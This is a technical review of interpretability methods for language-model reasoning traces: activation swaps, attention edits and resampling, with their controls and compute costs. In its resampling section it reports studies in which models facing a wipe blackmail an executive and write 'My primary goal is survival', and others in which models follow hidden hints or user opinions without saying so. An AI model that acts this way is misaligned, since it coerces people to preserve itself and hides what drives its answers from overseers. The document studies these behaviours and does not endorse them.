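| the full stop, from layer 20 up | 9, if this activation carries the leftover |

If the model writes "35+9=44", the text itself now contains a 9 that supports the swap, but the prompt still doesn't.

This situation cannot arise in the shapes network, because its second hidden layer takes input only from the first, so nothing downstream of a swap can access the original shapes. A single pass through a language model is an intermediate case. Layers above the swap can still attend to earlier positions, but only a limited number of layers remain. In a long generation, the model makes another full pass over the earlier context for every new token.

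Both results of the swap are therefore ambiguous. If the model writes 35+3, the activation may not carry the leftover, or it may carry it and the network recovered the 3 from somewhere else. If the model writes 35+9, the algorithm may be right, or the mixture may have triggered a computation that never happens in ordinary runs.

### Swaps that the rest of the run can undo

Garg and Beck provide evidence on how the old value could come back. They trained a ten-layer attention-only network exclusively on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It could still often predict the next number when some of the earlier ones were missing or wrong.

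At the first layer, copying in an activation from the undamaged run changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much at a damaged position as at an undamaged one. By the third or fourth layer, copying had a larger effect at undamaged positions, and near the top almost all of the effect was at the last position, where the network makes its prediction. The five pretrained models showed the same shift at varying depths.

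In the puzzle, this means that the place where the model wrote the leftover may be the right place to swap only in the lower layers. Higher up, other positions have already collected the number, and changing it at its origin does nothing. A failed swap at one layer and position is weak evidence that the network doesn't store the variable. (These experiments concern damaged prompts in a single pass, so the application to swapped activations in a trace is an inference.)

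*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) swaps activations during generation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Using two runs of the same prompt is a good design because their activations are identical until the first sampled token, and the swapped-in activations can't conflict with the prompt.

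Akarlar replaced one layer's activation at the first generated token and let the run continue, with 24 trials for each layer:

| Swap | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| false run's activation into a correct run | 87.5% became false | 68.5% |
| correct run's activation into a false run | 33.3% became correct | 16.0% |

Akarlar reads this as an asymmetry between two basins of attraction, with false answers easy to fall into and hard to leave. The second row has three controls. Activations from correct runs of other prompts made 12.5% of false runs correct, as did activations from other false runs of the same prompt. Resampling the prompt gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. The best layer does better than resampling ($p = 0.025$), but it is the best of 28, and the p-value is not corrected for having tried them all.

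The first row has no controls, although they matter more there. If resampling these prompts gives a correct answer only about one time in ten, any disturbance that causes the answer to be resampled could make most correct runs go wrong. To show that the content of the false run's activation matters, Akarlar would have to insert unrelated activations into correct runs too. An account based on two conflicting records would also predict resistance in both directions, since a correct run still has its own text and cache. The high rate of corruption may therefore reflect damage from the swap more than information it transferred.

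Akarlar also held the swap at layer 20 for up to four consecutive tokens. The share of false runs that became correct rose from 12.5% with one token to 33.3% with four, which Akarlar takes as evidence that escape requires sustained intervention. But the results for a single token at this layer are 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different parts of the paper, so the apparent benefit of holding the swap is no larger than the variation between repeats of the same condition.

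An informal result in the same paper better fits the idea of a surviving record. Akarlar found a direction in the activations that distinguished false from correct runs about 80% of the time, then removed it during generation. The model still gave false answers, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps.

### Swapping before the first word

We could avoid conflicts with the written trace by intervening before the model writes one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written thinking. The prompts contained rules that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "at least 300 words". For between 10% and 20% of prompts, the answer passed in one mode and failed in the other. Thinking tended to help with rules that require planning or counting across the whole answer, and to hurt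 with rules about exact form.

For each of 215 such reversals in four models, Senthil Kumar copied activations from the passing mode into the failing mode's processing of the prompt, one component of one layer at a time. After each swap, the model wrote its whole response again. At least one swap corrected the failure in 52% of the cases involving exact form, but in only 31% of those involving planning. Senthil Kumar suggests that success at planning depends more on what the network computes while it writes the trace.

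Under this design, the model writes everything after the swap, so no earlier reasoning can contradict the swapped-in state. In the puzzle, we could use this design to test whether the network already has 3×7+5 before it writes the first word. We couldn't use it to test the list of untried moves after 5×7=35, because that state doesn't exist until the model has written part of the trace. Senthil Kumar notes that the method can't recover computation inside the trace.

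It is also hard to see how these particular swaps could transfer anything about one mode to the other. The two modes use the same prompt, except that the version without thinking adds an empty thinking block at the end. Activations depend only on the current and earlier positions, so the copied ones should be almost identical to those they replace.

Tiny rounding differences can still change a response when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and the new response may pass where the old one failed. This would explain why success rates hardly differed between attention and feedforward parts, or between shallow and deep layers. Copying the failing run's own activations back into it would show how many failures disappear without any real change, but Senthil Kumar reports no such control.

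### An edit that changes where the network looks

A swap or edit can also change which record the network uses. Kang, Musker and colleagues argue in the Brown University paper *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026) that the standard tools alter the mechanism they are supposed to reveal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on 256 additions of three-digit numbers, each with reasoning in a fixed format. For 111+435, the text adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

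Changing the 511 in "511+30=" to 611 should have changed the sum to 641, but the model followed the changed number in only 21.1% of cases for this step. On its own, this suggests that the model mostly doesn't use the written 511 to compute the sum.

Kang and colleagues then took control of the network's attention. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 other additions, with and without changed numbers, and forced the network to use them on the 256 test problems:

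| Attention used on the edited text | Followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| free to adjust | 21.1% |
| copied from runs with a changed number | 14.7% |
| copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |

The second condition shows that forcing attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The third suggests that the model takes the number from the text in ordinary runs but uses another source after an edit. If so, the 21.1% describes how the model handles an inconsistency rather than how it normally adds.

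Kang and colleagues also made the change inside the network, by swapping activations at one layer at a time. The model mostly gave the changed sum when the swap was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly the original sum when it was earlier or later. They propose that early layers detect a problem in time for the network to adjust, while a swap in the middle layers comes too late for that. Late swaps may fail simply because the network has already collected the number by then.

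The attention experiment is stronger evidence, but it has the same problem it is meant to expose, because the network would never combine edited text with the attention pattern of unedited text unaided. In addition, a program wrote the fixed-format reasoning, so even the unedited runs weren't strictly the model's own. The effect was weaker at most other steps of the addition. Copying attention patterns between texts also requires their positions to match, which they don't in free-form traces.

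### Harmless and harmful departures

An unnatural state may be harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) first shows how easily swaps produce one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that some swap will leave the region of natural states unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. A box would mean that every combination of values can occur. In the puzzle, some combinations can't occur, because the leftover has to be one of the numbers in the prompt.

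Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it makes no difference to the computation in question. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the departure $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

and the layer's result is the same as without the departure. Similarly, if the network uses only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter whether a swap produces 2 or an unprecedented 50.

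They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. In one example, a small network answers "A" whenever any of its three hidden units is active. The third unit is inactive on every ordinary input. Adding the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to a particular B input makes the network give the expected answer, "A", but only the third unit is active, which never happens with real A inputs.

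The damage can also be dormant, meaning it changes nothing in the tested context but would change the answer in another. This matters especially for long traces, where the context changes with every token. A swap might lead to the right next move and then disturb something a thousand tokens later. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling this out would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

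They also stress that whether an unnatural route is harmful depends on the claim. It matters if we claim that the model normally uses a certain activation to store the leftover, but not if we claim only that the activation can make the model write 35+9.

### The right answer by the wrong route

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether harmful swaps are the ones that end up furthest from natural states. They built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. After a swap, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them.

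In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen took the swaps that produced the intended pronoun and tested whether distance from the nearest natural states could identify the ones that worked only through a planted pathway. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The swaps that relied on the planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in the state alter the pronoun, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

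Their alternative looks at what happens after the swap. They record the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer, force the neurons to stay within those ranges, and run the rest of the computation again. If $D$ is the difference in score between the two possible answers after the swap, and $D_{\text{range}}$ is the difference with the neurons restricted, the measure is

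$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{range}})\big)}{\text{median } |D| \text{ in ordinary runs}}$$

A value of 1 means that unusual activity contributed as much to the decision as all activity does in a typical ordinary run. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Swaps in long traces could well create unusual combinations of this kind, since a 9 and a 3 are both ordinary values but cannot occur together.

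Liu and Chen also found that distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable is stored, favours hidden pathways. In the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways of the more visible kind. The search selects any direction that produces the right answer, and the planted pathway was often the easiest to use.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Standard swaps, including those found by the search, relied heavily on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of successes. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B in a task about singular and plural verbs, where about 30% of the search's rare successes looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the main directions in the activations. The reassurance is limited because the same check detected at most 2.6% of wrong-route successes when only the combination of neurons was unusual.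 The check also examines only the position where the model gives its answer and doesn't cover pathways that run through attention, so it would miss much of the conflict between old and new records in a trace.

### What each remedy does to the claim

The most thorough remedy is to swap every cached position. This leaves no old values to contradict the new ones, but it also turns the base run into the source run. In our example, the model would continue with 110+9, as would any network, whatever algorithm it follows.

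A useful version would replace only the part of each activation that represents the leftover, at every position that carries it. If the model then writes 35+9, we can claim that this part of the cache as a whole carries the leftover, but not that any particular position does. This would require a much larger search. We would have to match positions between traces of different lengths, and an alignment fitted at hundreds of positions could more easily succeed by chance. None of the experiments above did this.

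Holding the swap in place at each later step prevents the network from restoring the old value, but it can also override the updates we want to test. Suppose we hold the leftover at 4. The search fails with 35 and 4, goes back to 3×7=21, and should now have 5 left over, but we are still forcing a 4. A held swap therefore shows only that a value can control the moves while we impose it. To test the update as well, we have to release the swap at the point where the algorithm changes the variable, and choose that point before the run.

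A held swap can also succeed trivially. If we keep inserting activations from the upper layers of a run that is about to write "35−9", the model will probably write "35−9", whatever those activations represent. Using source runs with the same leftover but different upcoming words would help show whether the swap transfers the leftover or only the upcoming words.

Restricting swaps to nearly natural states gives stronger evidence about fewer cases. In a puzzle that asks for 10 from 2, 3 and 4, one run may have just written 3×4=12, leaving 2, and another 2×3=6, leaving 4. If we copy the whole pool of 6 and 4 into the first run, the model should then write 6+4=10. Both pools fit the prompt, so the swap conflicts only with the most recent line. But we can't swap the leftover number alone, because 12 with 4 left over is impossible, so we can't test whether the network stores the two numbers separately.

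Researchers can also build the restriction into the search for an alignment. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial tasks, it also made alignments work better on new classes of input. But the average exists only if some natural runs have those values, and no natural run combines a prompt of 3, 5 and 7 with a leftover of 9.

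Liu and Chen apply a similar penalty to later layers rather than where the swap is made. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they kept the search from using the genuine directions, the penalty made false successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways. The penalty can therefore steer the search towards a natural mechanism where one is available, but it can't show that one exists.

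The easiest remedy is to report a distance with each result. This lets readers see which swaps are extreme, though it doesn't make the claim stronger. Garg and Beck found that small movements from an undamaged state towards a damaged one had nearly proportional effects on the output. At the full distance, the departure from proportionality in the final layer was six to eight times as large when the model failed as when it recovered. A large distance is therefore a reasonable warning, but the planted pathways show that a small one doesn't guarantee the state is still meaningful. The angle between damaged and undamaged states predicted recovery well in Garg and Beck's small networks but less reliably in the pretrained ones.

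For a trace, measuring the disturbance through the algorithm's own predictions would be more informative. We can take the source from a run with different wording but the same leftover, so the algorithm predicts that the swap should change nothing. Suppose these swaps change the next move in 25% of rollouts beyond the usual variation between samples, and swaps to a leftover of 9 change it in 35%. Most of the 35% may then be damage from mixing two runs. If the same-leftover swaps change the next move in only 2% of rollouts, the 35% is much better evidence that the activation carries the leftover.

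## What can resampling show that editing cannot?

The model may correct an edited sentence, and swapping an activation leaves two conflicting records in the cache. Resampling avoids both problems because the model writes the alternative itself. A researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence, draws many rollouts from that point, and keeps those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. The answers in these rollouts show what tends to happen without the original sentence.

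In the puzzle with 3, 5 and 7, we could cut the trace after the dead end, just before "3×7=21". With the probabilities invented earlier for the terse trace, about 80 of 100 rollouts would write 3×7=21 and about 20 would write 3×5=15. From 15 and 7, a depth-first search would fail three times (22, 8 and 105) and then backtrack. We can check whether the model does this in those 20 rollouts, which contain no inserted error for it to notice.

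### How much one sentence changes the answer

The team behind *Thought Anchors* applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They chose ten competition problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. If $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ the one that replaces it, the counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

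$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\big)$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when the rollouts keep $S_i$, the other distribution comes from rollouts that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and $D$ is the KL divergence. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different. For a search, this test is as crude as a sentence category, since "3×7=21" and "3×5=15" would probably count as the same.

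Suppose the model answers correctly in 80% of rollouts that keep a sentence. Of 100 replacements, 60 differ in meaning and lead to the right answer half the time, while the other 40 restate the original and do as well as it did. The importance is then 0.22 nats. Without the filter, accuracy after replacement would be 62% and the importance only 0.09. (An appendix warns that the unfiltered measure may overestimate sentences that keep coming back, but restatements dilute the effect, so it should underestimate them.)

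Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, were more important than recalled facts and calculations. A Llama model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first bit is a leading zero. The accuracy of its rollouts declines, then rises sharply when sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the calculations that produce 19 come later. That method gives calculations the highest scores.

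A calculation can therefore be necessary and still have low importance, if the plan before it made the right answer likely whatever sentence came next. Calculations also have fewer replacements with a different meaning, and the team warns that estimates become unreliable when fewer than ten remain. KL divergence estimated from so few rollouts also tends to be too high. That bias would raise the importance scores of calculations, so it can't explain why planning scored higher.

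The ranking seems to depend on the task. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the experiment in 2026 on 18 ambiguous criminal cases, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*). They found that the most influential sentences mostly recalled facts of the case, and they suggest that a verdict requires gathering many facts, whereas mathematics requires more planning. The project lasted only five days and used computer-generated cases, but its result is a reason not to extend the finding about planning beyond mathematics.

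### Which steps influence which

Final answers are too coarse for our puzzle. A model that always solves it gives the same answer after every replacement, so all its sentences have zero importance. *Thought Anchors* also defines the influence of one sentence on a later one:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

A close paraphrase of $S_j$ counts as an appearance. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. Scoring every pair of sentences gives a graph of which steps make which others more or less likely.

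These scores combine a sentence's direct influence with its influence through the sentences in between. To isolate the direct influence, the team blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predicted tokens of each later sentence changed. They also looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. When the team switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% if they chose receiver heads, and to 37.3% if they chose mostly random other heads from the same layers.

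The methods agree only weakly, although the abstract describes them as consistent with one another. The average rank correlation with the resampling scores was 0.20 for blocked attention and 0.22 for receiver heads. Both correlations were positive in nearly every trace, so the measures have something in common, but neither could replace resampling. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own. JeaniceK and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between average attention and importance, and little overlap among their measures. The figures in *Thought Anchors* were nearly the same, although JeaniceK and colleagues describe them as high and contrast them with their own.

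### Content that comes back

In a second paper, *Thought Branches*, much of the same team (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is not enough to support any causal claim, because it is one draw from a distribution. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a study of overthinking, gives an idea of how much a single draw can mislead. On problems where the original trace had gone wrong through overthinking, 23.8% of resampled traces did so too, compared with 2.1% on problems where the original had stayed correct. The problem clearly affects how often this happens, but even where the original trace had gone wrong, most resampled traces did not repeat the failure.

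Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new continuation, and if it is similar enough, cut the text there and resample again. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the content survives. They then define a stricter importance, which they call counterfactual++, using only rollouts in which the content never returns:

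$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D\big(p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\big)$$

They tested both measures on a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. For each of four large reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other category of sentence. On the stricter measure, their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, while a change in the blackmail rate from 53% to 50% would give about 0.002. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had more influence.

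The filter for counterfactual++ uses text written after the intervention, which makes high scores hard to interpret. If we applied it to "3×7=21", we would keep only rollouts that never make 21. None of these can solve the puzzle, so the sentence would appear decisive for any method, including depth-first search and the network that settled on 3×7+5 at the start. Similarly, a model can hardly send a blackmail email without formulating the threat somewhere, so rollouts without such a plan will mostly not end in blackmail, and the filter itself produces part of the high score for planning.

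The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection is more likely to exaggerate an influence than to hide one. But the score covers only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out a motive that operates without appearing in the text.

### Sampled sentences and inserted ones

Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with editing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed alternatives into traces heading for blackmail or whistleblowing. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

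The off-policy sentences had small and inconsistent effects on the outcome, mostly near zero. The sampled ones had larger effects in a consistent direction, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The immediate reactions differed less, and in mathematics the order partly reversed:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no immediate effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no immediate effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
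|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| from another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues say that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, as if the model treated it as "not me" or "not relevant". This fits the self-correction experiments, but the mathematics results show that a model doesn't always ignore off-policy text.

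The two kinds of intervention also differ less than they seem to. In an undisturbed run, the activations depend only on the text, so a sentence has the same effect at a given point whether the model samples it or a researcher types the same tokens. The methods differ only in which sentences they test. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere, while the sampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan just before it and may work better because it is more specific. Sampling also produces doubt most readily where the model is already inclined to doubt, and the outcome may be more open there. A fairer comparison would insert handwritten doubt only at those points.

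Because the text determines the activations, researchers can also move a trace to another prompt to test the effect of the text alone. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved longer and longer openings of the trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each opening.

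The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually along the trace, with no single turning point. Across Macar and colleagues' full set of traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this *nudged* reasoning, in which many small choices are biased in the same direction. After the move, the cache no longer contains the hint, so the remaining influence must come through the written reasoning. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a follow-up on a personal website, reports that such openings also sway models from other families, further evidence that the bias is in the words. However, all these traces were chosen because they ended in the hinted answer. Moving more of an unhinted trace that reached the same wrong answer would also raise that answer's share, so we would need such traces for comparison to see how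 much of the rise is due to the hint.

Another experiment shows that a sentence's effect depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, and measured how the rate of "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. They write that calling a candidate overqualified was among the strongest influences towards "no". Yet in their detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences with the most positive effects for four of the eight résumés. One possible reason is that the model wrote it after listing senior positions, when it might otherwise have written something worse for the candidate.

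### What it costs

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29.2 tokens per sentence. Suppose a trace has $N=100$ sentences of this length $\ell$, and we draw $R=100$ rollouts before each one. If every rollout is as long as the rest of the original trace, the number of generated tokens is

$$R\,\ell\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2} = 100 \times 29.2 \times 5{,}050 \approx 14.7 \text{ million}$$

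That is 5,050 times the length of the trace. This total already covers both sides of each comparison, because the rollouts that keep one sentence are the same ones we draw before the next. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length. With sentences of the same length, resampling one trace on the hard mathematics problems discussed earlier would require between about 845 million tokens, at the shortest average trace length, and about 11 billion, at the longest.

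Even with this much computation, the estimates are only moderately precise. When the success rate is near 50%, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If only ten of those rollouts differ in meaning from the original, an estimate from those ten has a standard error of 16 points.

Macar and colleagues name the compute required as their main limitation and suggest concentrating on selected positions. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) did this with about five steps from each of 6,000 traces. Even so, it drew 11.52 million continuations, with 128 rollouts from each of three states per step. The interview experiment instead drew one rollout per sentence from each of 500 traces and averaged over similar sentences. This takes about five times as many rollouts as drawing 100 per sentence on a single trace,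 but the result describes what the model usually does.

Limiting the length of each rollout also saves tokens, but it can create false turning points. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, cutting each trace at various points and allowing 1,024 further tokens of reasoning. Some traces seemed to contain a breakthrough, where most continuations suddenly began to succeed. But when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, one model solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of its trace. The supposed breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution fitted within the limit.

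Bulut therefore compared each continuation with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model showed a large advantage from the existing text that a fresh start couldn't match under the study's rules. Existing text was still useful, mostly because it saved tokens, and it beat a fresh start in all nine exactly matched comparisons of long openings. This criticism applies to claims about when a trace becomes solvable. It applies less to counterfactual importance, because that measure compares two sentences at nearly the same point, with about the same number of tokens left.

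### From influence to a rule

A graph of influences doesn't specify the rule that connects the steps. Suppose resampling shows that "35×3=105" makes a return to 3, 5, 7 much more likely. The model may go back because it has no untried moves, as in depth-first search, or because it always goes back after three failures. Both rules produce the same arrow in the graph, but they predict different next moves in a rollout where the model writes 35+3, 35−3 and then 35+3 again. Depth-first search predicts 35×3, which is still untried, while the other rule predicts a return. The wordy trace from earlier followed the second rule here. One trace isn't enough to choose between the rules, but 100 rollouts from that point would give a distribution of next moves, and we could score each rule by the distance between its predictions and that distribution.

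This distribution is more useful than the graph for a correctness criterion. It gives probabilities for the next translated state, which the step condition for sampled text requires, and it covers states that the model actually reaches. An algorithm that doesn't match the distribution is therefore wrong about ordinary runs, and an unnatural edit can't explain the failure.

Passing is weaker evidence, because resampling can test only changes that the model makes by chance. After 5×7=35, the model will almost never write "That leaves 9". If it did so once in a million rollouts, we would need about 100 million rollouts to collect 100 examples, so the intervention that best distinguishes the search from the settled network is impractical. Resampling also cannot remove 3×7 from a list that exists only in activations.

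The sentences that do appear also fit the network's hidden state. Suppose the puzzle is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 4, and the network computes both solutions, 3×4−2 and 2×3+4, before it writes anything. If we resample the first move and keep the rollouts that begin with 2×3=6, they will continue with 6+4=10, as a search from 6 and 4 would. But the network wrote 2×3 because it had already computed the rest of that solution. It would rarely write 2×4=8, which cannot lead to 10, so we would hardly ever see how it continues from numbers for which it had not already computed a solution.

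The effect of a sentence is similarly hard to interpret. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used more than 200,000 rollouts from four models to find the sentences where a model commits itself to agreeing with the user. Probes on the activations recognised these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, and at high levels of commitment they did better than classifiers that used only the text. So when a rollout contains such a sentence, the model also tends to be in a recognisable internal state. If the answers in these rollouts differ from those in others, the cause may be the words, what the network computed while processing them, or both.

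An error-free edit, like the earlier one on the puzzle with 2, 3 and 4, can separate some of these possibilities. If we insert "2×4=8. That leaves 3.", a network doing depth-first search should try 8+3, 8−3 and 8×3 before going back, while one that only writes out prepared solutions should go back at once.

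## Which multi-step computations have been tested against an algorithm?

The predictions about 2×4=8 come from a stated algorithm, but few experiments on multi-step reasoning start from one. Most show that changing an activation or a step changes the answer, which would be true of almost any procedure the network could follow.

### Reasoning states that change the answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* copies activations from a worked solution into a run that has to answer directly. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.6% of the time with written steps and 8.7% without them. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one copied activation led the direct run to the right answer, compared with 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's six exceptions were all among the roughly 200 questions it had got wrong with written steps.

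A question counts as solved here if any copy succeeds. The team tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, so a 150-token solution in a 32-layer network gives around 2,400 attempts. In Llama, a single attempt succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer. As a control, the team took the successful attempts and replaced the copied activation with a random vector of the same magnitude, and 20.7% of them still produced the right answer. So the content of the activation matters for most successes. But the 99.5% should be compared with the share of questions that random vectors would solve given 2,400 attempts per question, and they would probably solve many.

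The copied activations also probably do not contain a solution. Copies from the first quarter of the written steps worked best, and when the model had enough room to write, a single early position and layer was enough for 71% to 80% of the questions. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when the copy made it write out its reasoning in full, and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a number. The direct prompt had told the model not to show its steps. An early activation from a worked solution may cancel that instruction, so that the model solves the problem in writing as it usually does.

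*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* used a much smaller sample, 32 simple word problems, and a model with half a billion parameters. Copying the output of one attention head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the team chose the three most effective heads for each part of speech and copied all their outputs together into the position where the direct answer begins. This moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the run with written steps. Outputs from a different problem moved them less, and random vectors didn't reproduce the effect. Something specific to the reasoning run seems to transfer, and part of it isn't tied to the numbers in the problem.

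The team then switched off the selected heads while the model wrote its steps:

| Heads switched off | Problems solved, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| none | 21 |
| selected with activations from reasoning | 0 |
| selected with random activations | 4 |
| chosen at random | 12 |

The heads that reacted most to random activations were nearly as important as those selected with real reasoning. The gap of four problems in a sample of 32 could easily be chance ($p = 0.125$ on a sign test), although ranking heads by a different measure widened it to 2 against 9. Some of the damage also had little to do with reasoning. Models with missing heads left out the phrase that introduces the answer, or confused the problem with the worked example in the prompt.

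Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for ingredients that a direct answer and a reasoned answer have in common. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They record the activation at the answer position twice, without written reasoning and after it, and find the set $S$ of features that are active both times. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $d_i$, they remove the shared features from the direct run's activation $r$ and measure the fall in the probability of the answer:

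$$r' = r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i, \qquad \Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid r) - P(\text{answer} \mid r')$$

They interpret a large fall as a sign that the written reasoning is faithful.

The controls are good. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the total change to the activation was equally large. Overlap alone was a poor predictor, since above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median fall by only 8%. But a feature could pass this test just by representing the answer. Wang and colleagues include only questions where both runs give the same answer, and they examine the network just before it gives that answer. A feature that means "the answer is B" would be active in both runs, and removing it would lower the probability of B. The network that computed 3×7+5 at the start would do very well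 on this test, because it has the solution with or without the written search.

### Steps as variables

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, come closer to a causal model of a process in time. They study models that reason without words, by feeding the top layer's activation back in as the next input where an ordinary model would feed in a token. These models always take six such steps, so every step has a counterpart in every run. With $x$ for the question and $\epsilon_t$ for any randomness, the causal model is

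$$H_t = f_t(H_1, \dots, H_{t-1}, x, \epsilon_t), \qquad Y = g(H_1, \dots, H_6, x, \epsilon_y)$$

where $H_t$ is the activation at step $t$ and $Y$ is the answer.

The researchers set one step at a time to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models, and the most sensitive step was often in the middle. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it changed in mostly under 10% of cases. To measure the influence of one step on another, they changed the earlier step, made the model answer immediately after the later one, and recorded how much the probabilities changed. Influence often skipped steps, whereas in ordinary written reasoning, which they divided into up to six parts for comparison, it mostly passed from each part to the next.

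The functions $f_t$ in this causal model are the network's own computations, so they match the network by definition. The model doesn't specify what $H_3$ stands for or which answer should follow when $H_3$ changes. The network is also unlikely ever to produce a value of zero, so some of the answers may have changed because of damage.

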